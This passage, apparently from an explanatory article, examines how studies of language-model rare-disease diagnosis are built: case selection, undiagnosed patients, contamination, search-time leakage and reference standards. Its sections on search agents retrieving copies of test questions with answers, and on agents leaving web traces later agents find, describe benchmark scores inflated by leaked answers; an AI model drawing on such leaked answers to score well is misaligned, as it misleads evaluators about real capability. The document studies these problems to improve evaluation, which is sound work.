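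When a disease is very rare, researchers may have to select cases and controls separately. *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* describes how one team used a case-control design to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school, because so few of the children had impaired hearing. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* favours the safer option of drawing both cases and controls from one defined group of patients. To test flagging software, for example, a hospital with a million records could take all 500 patients with a confirmed rare disease and a random 5,000 of the rest. Each person in the random sample represents about 200 patients, so 10 false alarms among the 5,000 would mean about 2,000 in the whole hospital.

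### DeepRare's results by source of cases

Zhao and colleagues published DeepRare in *Nature* in February 2026. They tested it on nine sets of cases from different sources, so their results help show how much the choice of cases matters.

In DeepRare, a central language model (DeepSeek-V3 by default) directs the tools. It first converts any free text into phenotype terms. After the searches, two conventional diagnostic programs suggest diseases that fit the terms. The central model drafts a list of five diseases, looks up each one and checks it against the patient's features. If it rules out all five, it searches more widely and starts again.

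The headline results seem to show a steep decline from published cases to hospital cases, but they don't all use the same central model. With phenotype terms alone, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 78% of 40 cases from papers, 58% of 975 cases from Xinhua Hospital and 29% of 1,875 cases from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Zhao and colleagues obtained the 78% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the other two results with DeepSeek-V3. With DeepSeek-V3, the figure for the published cases was 70%, or three fewer patients. The pattern is less clear in the results for eight of the nine sets, all obtained with DeepSeek-V3.

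| Source of cases | Cases | Diseases | DeepSeek-V3 alone, top-1 | DeepRare, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchmaker Exchange (papers) | 40 | 17 | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| LIRICAL (papers) | 370 | 252 | 33.2% | 56.0% |
| Deciphering Developmental Disorders (papers) | 2,283 | 2,150 | 34.0% | 43.0% |
| RAMEDIS (submitted by researchers) | 624 | 74 | 40.1% | 72.6% |
| MyGene2 (shared by families and doctors) | 146 | 58 | 20.8% | 72.6% |
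| Hannover outpatient clinic | 88 | 39 | 42.1% | 57.0% |
| Xinhua Hospital | 975 | 314 | 42.4% | 58.3% |
| MIMIC-IV discharge notes | 1,875 | 355 | 14.6% | 29.2% |

Published cases were not always easier. DeepRare did worse on the largest set of published cases than on the patients from Hannover or Xinhua. That set has almost as many diseases as cases, whereas the Matchmaker Exchange set has only 17 diseases, so part of the difference may come from the mix of diseases. DeepSeek-V3 without tools did worst on the 40 Matchmaker Exchange cases and best at Xinhua. Much of DeepRare's rise from 5% to 70% on those 40 cases comes from its library of past cases, which contained very similar patients. Spectrum bias therefore can't explain all of these results, but they do show that one system's recall can vary more than twofold with the choice of cases.

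Such variation makes an overall average hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report an average recall of 57.18% for DeepRare, but they weight the seven public sets equally, so a set of 40 cases counts as much as one of 2,283. Weighting each case equally would give about 44%, and neither average reflects the mix of patients at any actual clinic.

The choice of patients also matters within a single hospital. DeepRare's top-1 recall from phenotype terms was 58.3% for all the Xinhua test patients but 39.9% for the 168 who had exome data. If the two runs used the same settings, recall was about 62% for the patients without exome data. One likely reason for the gap is that doctors order exome sequencing when they can't identify a disease more simply. If so, a study that included only sequenced patients, perhaps to get more certain diagnoses, would have harder cases than the hospital's average.

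### Who dropped out of the records

The 975 Xinhua patients are a small and unusual subset of the hospital's patients. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to help filter records collected from 42,248 people between 2014 and 2025. They did much the same with the Boston discharge notes.

| | Xinhua patients | MIMIC-IV discharge notes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 42,248 | 331,794 |
| Removed: no rare-disease diagnosis | 28,150 | 318,976 |
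| Removed: incomplete information | 8,278 | 3,633 |
| Remaining | 5,820 | 9,185 |
| Used for testing (the most recent) | 975 | 1,875 |

"Incomplete information" means that the software could not extract phenotype terms that matched the Human Phenotype Ontology. At Xinhua, this criterion removed 8,278 of the 14,098 patients with a rare-disease diagnosis, or 59%. A model in daily use would encounter many more patients with such thin records, but DeepRare's published top-1 recall of 58.3% covers only the better-documented two-fifths of diagnosed patients. If DeepRare had failed on every excluded patient, and if thin records were as common among recent patients as among earlier ones, its recall would have been 58.3% × 5,820 / 14,098, or about 24%. This estimate is pessimistic because a doctor using the system could type in the missing symptoms.

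Of the 28,150 people without a rare-disease diagnosis, many presumably had no rare disease, while others had one that nobody had identified.

The MIMIC-IV cases have a different weakness, which may make 29% too low an estimate for a diagnostic clinic. A discharge note covers everything that happened during a hospital stay, so if a patient with a long-established rare disease comes in for a hip operation, the note will mostly be about the hip. Zhao and colleagues mention complications after surgery among the irrelevant findings in these records. They think this noise makes the test more rigorous, which is reasonable if the model is meant to read discharge notes, but a genetics clinic receives letters about the problem that needs explaining.

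*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to select cases from the same Boston records, searching the text of the notes rather than relying on diagnosis codes. Studies often find patients through the International Classification of Diseases codes that hospitals assign to diagnoses. Eiz AlDin and colleagues point out that over half of Orphanet's entries have no direct equivalent among these codes, so such studies miss many rare diseases. Their software flagged 223 of 1,000 sampled patients as having a rare disease. Four medical students then checked each mention, and the researchers kept only those on which at least three students agreed, leaving 145 patients.

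The researchers then extracted an average of about 128 phenotype terms per patient from the notes. Zhao and colleagues had obtained about 10 per patient from the same hospital's notes, so the number depends heavily on the extraction method. Given the terms, five models each listed ten diseases. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, found 40.1% of the 192 disease mentions, or 35.2% when scored by patient. All five were older models that anyone can download, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current models could do. The study does show how different a hospital record can be from a published case, which had only 16 terms on average in Reese and colleagues' collection.

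Typical patients were easier for the models to diagnose. When a model listed the correct disease, the patient's terms overlapped more with that disease's Orphanet profile. Eiz AlDin and colleagues also found that when the models missed a disease, the patient usually had at least one term from its profile. They conclude that most failures came from poor ranking rather than missing information. That conclusion seems too strong, because one matching term among 128 is weak evidence, and by their own count some terms are linked to more than 1,000 diseases.

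### Cases made from textbook descriptions

Some test cases describe a disease rather than a patient. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, tested ChatGPT-4o on the 121 diseases in China's first official catalogue of rare diseases. They removed the name and other giveaways from a description of each disease's symptoms, then asked for one main diagnosis and five alternatives. The model was right for 109 of the 121 diseases (90.1%).

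Several choices contributed to this high score. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the disease, or a broader category that included it, appeared anywhere among the six suggestions. For 15 of the 109 correct answers, it appeared only among the alternatives, so the main diagnosis was right for 94 of 121 diseases, or 78%. The catalogue lists only diseases with an established way to diagnose them and an available treatment, which are probably better known than most. Most importantly, a description of a disease lists its characteristic features together, while a real patient usually has only some of them, along with unrelated complaints. The study therefore measures whether a model can recognise a disease from its description. Passing this test is weak evidence that a model will succeed with patients, although a model that fails it will probably struggle with them.

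Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, used stricter scoring and newer models. They wrote one standardised scenario for each of 40 diseases that affect bones, joints or movement, and scored only each model's main diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 36 of 40 right (90%). They acknowledge that the text-only format may have favoured the models, since orthopaedic doctors normally also rely on scans and physical examination.

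The 90% in these studies can't be compared directly with the 40% in *MIMIC-RD*, because the models, inputs and scoring all differ. Results for the same model on different cases are more informative. GPT-4o gave the right main diagnosis for 78% of the catalogue descriptions, but ranked the correct disease first for only 14% of the MIMIC-IV patients in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on the orthopaedic scenarios and 39% on *House M.D.* Even these comparisons are imperfect, because GPT-4o received full descriptions in one study and a list of terms in the other, and Gupta and colleagues scored answers with a program that compares spellings and can reject a correct synonym. Still, the gaps are so large that the choice of cases probably accounts for a good part of them.

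### Patients whom nobody has diagnosed

Graessner and colleagues estimate that around half of all patients with a rare disease have no diagnosis. If so, a recall figure describes only the diagnosed half, and it is unclear how well it represents all patients.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients with rare diseases, of whom 500 eventually get a diagnosis. The model lists the correct disease for 300 of these 500, a recall of 60%. For the 500 undiagnosed patients, nobody knows whether the model's list includes the correct disease. Recall over all 1,000 patients could therefore be anywhere from 30% (300 / 1,000), if the list never includes the correct disease for the undiagnosed patients, to 80% (800 / 1,000), if it always does.

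If a share s of patients have a diagnosis and recall among them is r, recall over all patients lies between s × r and s × r + (1 − s). The width of this range is 1 − s, the share of patients without a diagnosis. Adding solved cases to the study makes the estimate of r more precise but does not narrow the range. In a clinic that solves only 30% of its cases, 60% recall among solved cases means that overall recall could be anywhere from 18% to 88%.

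The model's true accuracy is probably in the lower part of the range, because unsolved patients tend to have less typical signs, and some have a disease that nobody has yet described, which the model is very unlikely to name. Researchers can narrow the range without relying on this assumption by storing the model's answers and following the patients. If doctors diagnose 100 of the 500 unsolved patients over the next three years, and the stored list contained the right disease for 30 of them, the range shrinks to between 33% and 73%. The model's results on these 100 patients are also the best available estimate of how it does on the remaining 400.

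### Building a representative sample

Published cases are still useful for an early, cheap comparison of several models. To predict how a model will do in a clinic, researchers should define the study group by how patients arrive rather than by their final diagnosis. The rule could be "every child referred to this clinic with a suspected genetic disease between 1 January and 30 June". Researchers should enrol everyone who meets the rule, in order of arrival, because doctors who choose whom to include may favour memorable patients. If the clinic is too busy to enrol everyone, they can enrol a random sample of eligible patients.

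A team that can't wait for new patients can build a similar series from past records, but it should start from the clinic's referral log, not a list of confirmed diagnoses. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that doctors order the decisive test only for some patients, depending on earlier results, so selecting tested patients from a routine database doesn't give a fair sample of everyone suspected of having the disease.

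Next, the researchers save a copy of the record as it stands on the day the doctor would consult the model, and the model sees nothing added later. The timing of this cut-off matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues' results differed by nearly 28 points between their two cut-offs, and in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, accuracy on a rare disease improved as the researchers revealed more of the case. Chen and colleagues criticise most existing studies for relying on static, retrospective cases, which can't show when in a patient's care a model could have suggested the diagnosis.

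The published report should account for every patient in a flow diagram. With invented numbers, it might contain the following.

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Referred during the six months | 400 |
| Declined to take part | 20 |
| Enrolled | 380 |
| Rare disease confirmed within 12 months | 160 |
| Another explanation found | 60 |
| No diagnosis after 12 months | 160 |

Suppose the model's first five suggestions included the correct disease for 90 of the 160 patients with a confirmed rare disease, and another 16 of the 160 had records too thin for the model to use. Recall is 90 / 160, or 56%. Excluding the 16 would raise it to 90 / 144, or 62.5%, but they should count as failures because their doctors got no help from the model. If the 160 patients without a diagnosis all have a rare disease too, recall over all 320 lies between 28% and 78%, depending on how many of the undiagnosed patients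 the model got right. The 60 patients with another explanation don't affect recall, but they are needed to work out how often a positive answer is correct.

Even a consecutive series from one clinic may not match the patients of another, so researchers should also report results for separate groups. The most directly relevant grouping is typical versus atypical patients. One way to measure typicality is to count how many of the features that Orphanet lists as very frequent in the disease (present in at least 80% of patients) appear in the patient's frozen record. Researchers should set the cutoff before they see the results. Other hospitals can then adjust the results for their own mix of patients. Suppose recall is 75% for typical patients and 35% for atypical ones. Overall recall will be 67% in a study where 80% of patients are typical, but a clinic where only 40% are typical should expect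 51%.

Age matters because the signs of many diseases appear gradually, as with the toddler who has Bardet-Biedl syndrome. Ancestry matters most when the model receives DNA data. Common variants are probably harmless, but the databases used to identify them contain more people of European descent than of most other ancestries. This leaves more suspicious-looking variants to sort through when the patient is from a less represented group.

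The language of a case description can greatly affect some models' accuracy and have almost no effect on others'. Zhong and colleagues gave several models the same 121 descriptions in English and in Chinese. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the American company Meta, was right for 67.8% in English and 31.4% in Chinese. Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right for 47.9% in English and 51.2% in Chinese. A hospital whose doctors write their notes in Chinese would pick the worse of these two models if it relied on the English results.

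## Preventing the answer from leaking to the model

Even a representative set of cases gives a misleading result if the answers leak, meaning that the model can get them without diagnosing the patient. Answers can leak through the model's training data, a search during the test, or the case text itself.

### Knowing a disease and remembering a patient

Much of what a model learns about rare diseases comes from published case reports. A model trained on thirty reports of Bardet-Biedl syndrome may recognise the syndrome in a thirty-first patient, which is legitimate, as it would be for a doctor. But if the test patient is the subject of one of those thirty reports, the model may match the description to that report and repeat its diagnosis. A good test of whether help from a report is legitimate is whether it would also exist for the next patient who comes to the clinic, when there would be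 reports about other patients but not yet one about that patient.

The distinction is harder to apply to the rarest diseases. Orphanet can list a disease once the literature describes two unrelated patients, so a test case may be one of only two published. A fair test would then let the model use the other patient's report but not the test patient's. Researchers can block one article from a search tool, but they can't easily remove what a trained model has learned from it, so they need patients whom nobody has written about.

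### Published cases in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which probably includes many case reports. If a model remembers a share c of the test cases, then

observed accuracy = c × accuracy on remembered cases + (1 − c) × accuracy on new cases.

Suppose a model has memorized 40% of the test cases and gets 95% of those right, but gets only 50% of the others right. Its observed accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%. If the memorized cases are otherwise no easier than the rest, a hospital should expect 50% accuracy on new patients. Leakage can also reverse a ranking. A second model that has memorized none of the cases and gets 60% right would score lower on this test, even though it would be 10 points more accurate on new patients.

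Researchers normally observe only the 68%, and many combinations of the other three numbers would produce it. The formula still sets a limit on c. The cases in the benchmark of Reese and colleagues were all published, yet o1-preview ranked the correct disease first in only 23.6% of them. If the model got 95% of remembered cases right, it remembered at most 23.6 / 95, or about 25%, of the cases. So publication alone doesn't mean that a model can recall a patient, at least from a list of phenotype terms. But if c were even 10%, accuracy on the other cases would be only about 16%.

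Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, is a more direct risk because the examples often come from the same source as the test. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RaDaR partly on RareArena, which an overlapping team (Chen et al.) had built from case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They randomly set aside up to three cases per disease for testing, 12,938 in all, and trained on the rest. They describe no step to keep patients from the same paper in the same set.

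One paper often describes several relatives, or several patients with a fault in the same gene. These patients tend to share unusual features, and the same doctors describe them in similar words. Reese and colleagues' benchmark averages about seven cases per publication. Suppose researchers randomly put 80% of such cases in a training set and 20% in a test set. For a test patient from a paper with seven patients, the chance that the other six are all in the test set is 0.2⁶, less than 1 in 10,000, so nearly every such patient would have a relative or a similar case in the training set.

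The remedy is to split the cases by paper and by family, so that all related patients are on the same side of the split. Two versions of a case cut from one report at different points must also stay together. *MMRareBench* (Ning et al., 2026) avoided part of the problem by keeping only reports about a single patient, but that doesn't help when two papers describe the same family or when a later paper follows up the same patient. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* argues that accuracy claims in this field mean little unless researchers are transparent about how they split the cases.

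Chen and colleagues write that "benchmark contamination cannot be fully excluded", because some of their test cases come from public reports and the model they fine-tuned had already been trained on public text. They tried to reduce the risk by using reworded case descriptions and adding private hospital records.

Leakage through fine-tuning seems to explain little of RaDaR's accuracy. On the RareArena test cases, a smaller model trained only on real case reports scored 37.58%, and another trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.08%. Synthetic cases describe no real patients, so if training on patients from the same papers as the test cases were a large advantage, the model trained on real reports should have scored clearly higher. However, the synthetic cases covered more of the rarest diseases, which could have hidden a modest effect of leakage.

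A comparison with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, supports a similar conclusion. RaDaR's top-5 recall was 4.1 points higher than gpt-oss-120b's on the RareArena cases cut off before any diagnostic tests, and 4.8 points higher on the 211 private records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. If RaDaR's lead came from memorized reports, it should have been smaller on the private records. The comparison can't detect memorization from general training, because that could have raised both models' scores on RareArena.

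### Searching during the test

A model with a search tool can find a case report that was never in its training data. DeepRare, for example, uses the patient's phenotype terms as a search query. According to Zhao and colleagues, it tries Bing, Google and DuckDuckGo in turn until one works, and by default retrieves the first five pages. It also searches medical sources such as PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles. A smaller language model then summarises each page, with instructions to focus on the phenotype and the related disease.

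DeepRare also searches its own library of 67,795 cases for similar patients. One program selects the 50 cases whose terms are closest to the patient's, and a second program ranks them. A language model then judges whether each retrieved patient is likely to have the same disease. Separately, DeepRare sends the patient's terms to PubCaseFinder, an outside tool that matches patients to case reports in PubMed.

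These searches are sensible for a new patient. But when the test patient comes from a published paper, any of them might find that paper, and the model would then see both the patient's phenotype and the diagnosis in the summary.

Zhao and colleagues removed any case from the library that was identical to a test case. This rule does not by itself block access to the source article, which may still be on PubMed, on the open web or in PubCaseFinder's collection. The rule may also miss copies of test cases in the library, which includes 49,685 cases from the literature. If software extracted twelve terms from a report for the library and a curator chose ten from the same report for the test set, the records would differ and the library would keep its copy. Matching cases by the identifier of their source article would catch such pairs.

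Zhao and colleagues tested parts of DeepRare separately, with GPT-4o as the central model. They also tested PubCaseFinder by itself. The table gives the share of cases in which each ranked the correct disease first.

| Source of cases | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the case library | GPT-4o with the other tools and self-checking | PubCaseFinder alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchmaker Exchange (papers) | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
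| LIRICAL (papers) | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 37.8% |
| RAMEDIS (submitted by researchers) | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Hannover outpatient clinic | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 7.3% |

The tools other than the library added 40 and 8 points on the two sets from papers, and about 1 and 2 points on the other two. PubCaseFinder did far better on the papers than on the Hannover patients, and scored only 1.1% on the Boston hospital notes. Leakage of source articles would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if published patients resemble other published patients more than hospital patients do. Only a record of what the tools retrieved could show which explanation is right.

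The results from Xinhua Hospital are more reassuring, because those patients came from the hospital's own records and presumably no article describes most of them. DeepRare's top-1 recall there was about 16 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's alone. Zhao and colleagues also tested about 150 Xinhua patients whose diseases did not appear in the library. DeepSeek-V3 got 26.1% of these right and DeepRare got 37.3%, a gain of 11 points. So most of DeepRare's benefit remained when the library had no patient with the right disease.

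### How much search contamination changes a score

Research on other kinds of test shows that the effect of search leakage varies widely. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined three search agents from the company Perplexity. For about 3.4% of the 2,500 difficult questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%, but the overall score changed by only about half a percentage point because so few questions were affected.

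On GPQA, a set of science questions, the agents did no better on questions for which they had found a copy than on the rest, but a difference in difficulty between the two groups could have hidden an effect. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the same questions, an effect appeared for one of the agents. Repeating the same cases with and without access to the source is therefore a better test than comparing leaked cases with other cases.

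In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied medical exam questions and distinguished pages that only pointed to a test, pages that contained a question without its answer, and pages that contained both. The agent they studied most, Tongyi DeepResearch, opened a page with both question and answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian entrance exams, but for under 1% of those in MedXpertQA, a newer test. On MedMCQA, the agent had the right answer 19% of the time just before finding such a page and 79% just after. The 19% is somewhat too low because they counted steps with no answer yet as wrong. Finding the question without its answer did not consistently help.

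A high rate of leakage may not change the score much. Gemini Deep Research, a search agent from Google, visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams. It scored 97% without search, so search could have added at most three points, and it scored 99% with search. Leakage could raise scores far more on rare disease cases. GPT-4o alone ranked the correct disease first for only one of the 40 Matchmaker Exchange patients, and leaked articles could in principle supply the other 39 answers.

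Searches restricted to trustworthy sources can still leak answers. Wang and colleagues also tested Valyu, an agent that seems to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed. It found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test made from PubMed abstracts. A diagnostic model that searches only PubMed would have the same problem when its test cases come from PubMed.

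### Blocking sources and auditing the search

A study that uses published cases should give the search tool a list of blocked sources for each patient. The list should include the article that reported the case, any preprint or copy of it, and any review that describes the case. It should also include the test data, because RareBench, the public collection that contains all four sets in the table above, is on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues found leaked answers.

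Limiting searches by date adds protection, because an article about a patient can't appear before the patient falls ill. Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each test's release, and scores fell on two of their three tests. But Perplexity's date filter relied on information attached to each page, and that information was sometimes missing. A fixed offline copy of the permitted documents is more reliable, and Wang and colleagues recommend that all competing agents search the same closed collection. An offline copy also keeps one test run from affecting the next. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a forum post about a finding by the AI company Anthropic, describes how agents' searches can leave traces on the live web that later agents find.

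Researchers should also save every query, every address visited and the full text of every page retrieved, so that they can check for leaks. *Agent2World* (2025), which is about programs that simulate small worlds, checked 50 tasks for any run of ten words that appeared in both the retrieved text and the correct solution, and found none. In diagnosis, searching the log for the correct answer would raise too many false alarms, because the name of a disease appears on many legitimate pages. The audit should look for the source article's title and identifier, and for long passages that match the case description. It could still miss a reworded copy, so somebody should also read a sample of the logs. DeepRare's published references help, but they don't replace a full log, because a model may read a page without citing it.

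The best comparison runs every case three times: with no search, with search but its source article blocked, and with open search. Suppose top-1 recall is 40%, 52% and 63%, respectively. Legitimate searching then appears to add 12 points and the source articles another 11, so the hospital should expect recall nearer 52% than 63%.

Researchers should block only the article about the patient. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment in which researchers let agents search but removed every document that supported the correct answer. One model, MiniMax M2.5, scored 8.0%, compared with 44.5% when it had no tools. An agent may abandon a correct answer when it finds no support for it, so if researchers block everything about a disease, the fall in accuracy will exaggerate the amount of leakage.

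### Clues in the case text

A case description can give away the diagnosis even if nobody has published the case. The text may name the disease, or it may mention a treatment or specialist clinic that only makes sense once the disease is known. For example, a patient whose record lists infusions of alglucosidase alfa almost certainly has Pompe disease, and a note that the patient "attends the cystic fibrosis clinic" names the disease directly. A detail is leakage if it is in the record only because somebody has already diagnosed this patient, but information the doctor would have when consulting the model, such as a sister's known diagnosis, is legitimate.

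The two cut-off points in RaDaR's published test cases come from RareArena, which uses them to limit such clues. Its screening task leaves out all diagnostic tests, such as genome sequencing for a genetic disease or a test for the microbe behind a rare infection. Its confirmation task keeps everything up to the final diagnosis, including any decisive results. GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 33.1% of the 49,760 screening cases and 64.2% of the 22,901 confirmation cases. The two sets differ in size, so the cut-off may not explain the whole gap, but a text that reports a harmful variant in a gene linked to only one disease largely reveals the diagnosis. At the other extreme, *DxDirector* starts each RareArena case with only the patient's chief complaint, the problem that brought them to the doctor.

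Cutting the end of a text doesn't remove clues from the beginning. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* points out that some patients in PMC-Patients, the collection behind RareArena, already had their diagnosis when they saw the doctors who wrote up their case. It also warns that when a language model rewrites a case to remove such clues, it can change the clinical meaning. Someone with medical training has to check the result, as two physicians did for RareArena.

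Chen and colleagues cut off hospital records at the first explicit mention of the diagnosis, or used the whole admission record if it never named the disease. This rule is easy to apply and check, but it leaves in any earlier mention of a drug or clinic that could reveal the diagnosis. For their trial with doctors, they took the safer approach of also cutting cases off before definitive tests such as genetic testing.

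Cutting the record at the first mention of the disease also makes the amount of text depend on how quickly the doctors thought of it. The model might get one sentence for one patient and ten pages for another, and neither cutoff corresponds to a fixed moment at which a doctor would consult the model. Freezing every record at the same moment avoids this. Some frozen records will already name the correct disease as a suspicion, and the study should report those patients separately, since the model has little to add for them.

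Researchers can test for the remaining clues in two ways. They can search every record for the disease's synonyms and abbreviations, its genes and the drugs used mainly to treat it, then remove the sentences containing these terms and run the model again. They can also give the model a version of each record that contains only treatments, clinic names and tests ordered, with no symptoms or findings. If the model names the right disease for 30% of patients from that version, but for only 5% when given just their age, sex and department, the records contain strong clues.

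### Tests for memorised cases

Blocking and cutting do not remove what a model learned in training. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has memorised a case.

| Method | Sign of memory | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare cases from before and after the training cut-off | Lower accuracy on later cases | Later cases may be harder |
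| Reword the case | Accuracy falls | The model may still recognise the facts, or the new text may have lost information |
| Edit the case so that the correct answer changes | The model gives the old answer | The model may have overlooked the edit |
| Ask the model to complete the report | It reproduces the original text | It may recall the diagnosis without the wording |
| Measure how probable the model finds the text (a membership test) | The original is more probable than similar texts | Conventional wording is probable anyway |
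| Use private records | Lower accuracy than on published cases | The patients and the notes also differ |

Rewording a case reveals leakage only if the model depends on the original words. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports similar accuracy across ten languages on 4,917 case descriptions generated from phenotype terms. The models therefore probably didn't rely on exact wording, but a model could still recognise a case from an unusual combination of eight findings, which is the same in every language. If accuracy falls after rewording, researchers should reword some private cases in the same way. If accuracy on those falls equally, the rewording probably made the cases harder.

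Editing the facts of a published case is a more demanding test. For example, a report of a patient with Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, might mention an enlarged aorta, long limbs and a dislocated lens. If an expert replaces the dislocated lens with a split uvula, widely spaced eyes and twisted arteries, the case fits Loeys-Dietz syndrome better. A model that still answers "Marfan syndrome" may have memorised the report, or it may just favour the better-known disease, so the same edits should again be made to private cases as a control. The method needs an expert for every case, and careless edits can produce a medically impossible patient.

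If a model in a completion test receives the first half of a report and reproduces the second half nearly word for word, the report was almost certainly in its training data. Failing the test is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can remember the diagnosis without being able to recite the report. Membership tests require the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which developers of commercial models often don't provide. They also need comparison texts of the same age and style, or they may detect changes in how doctors write rather than whether the model was trained on the report.

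Another method is to check whether a test is on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a search for 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The search flagged 13.8% of them because the results shared many eight-word sequences with the question and contained the answer. Such a search misses paraphrases and measures only exposure. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found signs of exposure for between 1% and 47% of questions, depending on the test. Exposure was associated with clearly higher accuracy on two of the tests but had little impact on MMLU. An overlap rate is not an estimate of c in the formula, because a model may forget or never use much of the text in its training data.

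Private records are the best protection against the model having seen the answer in training, but doctors are most likely to publish the cases of their most unusual patients. Researchers should search the literature for each patient and exclude anyone whose case has been published. They should also make sure that the company running the model can't keep the records for training, or the cases will be useless for testing its next model.

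However, a difference between private and published results does not measure leakage, because it could easily come from the choice of patients. Results vary widely even between sets of the same kind. On private sets from four hospitals, RaDaR's top-5 recall ranged from 48.08% in Singapore to 84.07% at Xijing Hospital. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* reports a pooled top-1 recall of 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, both public collections.

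### Separating memory from difficulty in newer cases

Testing on cases published after a model's training cut-off makes it less likely that the model has memorised them. It may still have seen some, because developers may fine-tune a model on newer data after its stated cut-off, and a patient in a 2026 article may have appeared in a 2024 conference abstract. A model with a search tool could also look up the published case unless researchers restrict its searches.

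Even with correct dates, lower accuracy on newer cases doesn't prove that the model remembered the older ones. Some newer cases may involve diseases that had no name when training ended, so a model without search couldn't name them. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers discover 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year. Researchers can avoid this problem by limiting both sets of cases to diseases described before the training cut-off. Newer reports of long-known diseases may also be harder, since journals favour unusual presentations. Accounting for that requires a comparison with a person or system that can't have memorised either set.

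An older model can serve this purpose if its training ended before both sets appeared. In this invented example, every disease was known before the older model's cut-off.

| | Cases published in 2023 | Cases published in 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model (cut-off at the end of 2024) | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Older model (cut-off at the end of 2022) | 40% | 32% | 8 points |

The older model can't have memorised either set, so its 8-point fall reflects difficulty. If difficulty lowers both models' accuracy by the same number of points, the other 7 points of the newer model's 15-point fall are probably due to memory. But difficulty might instead lower accuracy in proportion. The older model kept 80% of its accuracy (32/40). If the newer model had done the same, it would have fallen from 60% to 48%. It fell to 45%, which leaves only 3 points for memory. A careful study would report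 both estimates and have enough cases to distinguish either from chance.

Doctors can replace the older model if they diagnose a sample of both sets without searching and say whether they recognise any patient. They are slower and more expensive, but few will have read the reports. Exomiser is a cheaper alternative if its database is older than both sets. Its disease profiles rely on published descriptions of patients, so a current version might already include findings from the reports in the test.

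## Establishing the true diagnosis and scoring the answers

To score a model's answers, researchers need to know which disease each patient really has, and they need a rule for deciding whether an answer names that disease. Both are difficult because a patient's recorded diagnosis can be wrong, and one disease may have several names and a dozen subtypes.

### Four kinds of reference standard

| Reference standard | Evidence | What it misses |
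|---|---|---|
| Molecular confirmation | A disease-causing variant in the patient's DNA | Non-genetic diseases, variants the test can't detect, and genes not yet linked to a disease |
| Expert panel | Specialists' reading of the whole record | Diseases that none of the specialists thinks of |
| Diagnostic codes | The codes a hospital entered for the patient | Diseases without a code of their own |
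| Follow-up | What becomes clear over later months or years | Slow or mild diseases, and patients who go elsewhere |

Molecular confirmation is the most convincing standard for a genetic disease. Zhao and colleagues had it for all 330 patients with exome data at their two Chinese hospitals. But many rare diseases aren't genetic. In Chen and colleagues' study of successive visits, only 37 of the 113 patients had a genetic disease, so requiring a genetic finding would have excluded the other 76.

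A negative genetic test doesn't rule out a genetic disease either. One of those 113 patients had lived with fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and exome sequencing of the blood had found nothing. RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum at the first visit. The doctors considered it at the fourth, and a genetic test on biopsied tissue then supported it. The variant was somatic, meaning it arose after conception and was in only some of the body's cells, so a blood test could easily miss it. A study that treated the blood test as final would have counted RaDaR's correct answer as a mistake.

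Expert panels are the usual choice when no single test is decisive. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used such panels. About 83% left out key information about how the panel worked, and only 36% explained how it handled disagreements. Because reporting remained poor, *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) set out 20 items that every such study should report. The 30 published studies checked against this list omitted a third of the items on average. Panels have another weakness for rare diseases, because their members may never have seen the disease in question.

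Diagnostic codes are easy to get because hospitals already have them, but over half of Orphanet's diseases have no directly equivalent code. If the hospital files such a disease under a broader code, a model that names the precise disease may be marked wrong.

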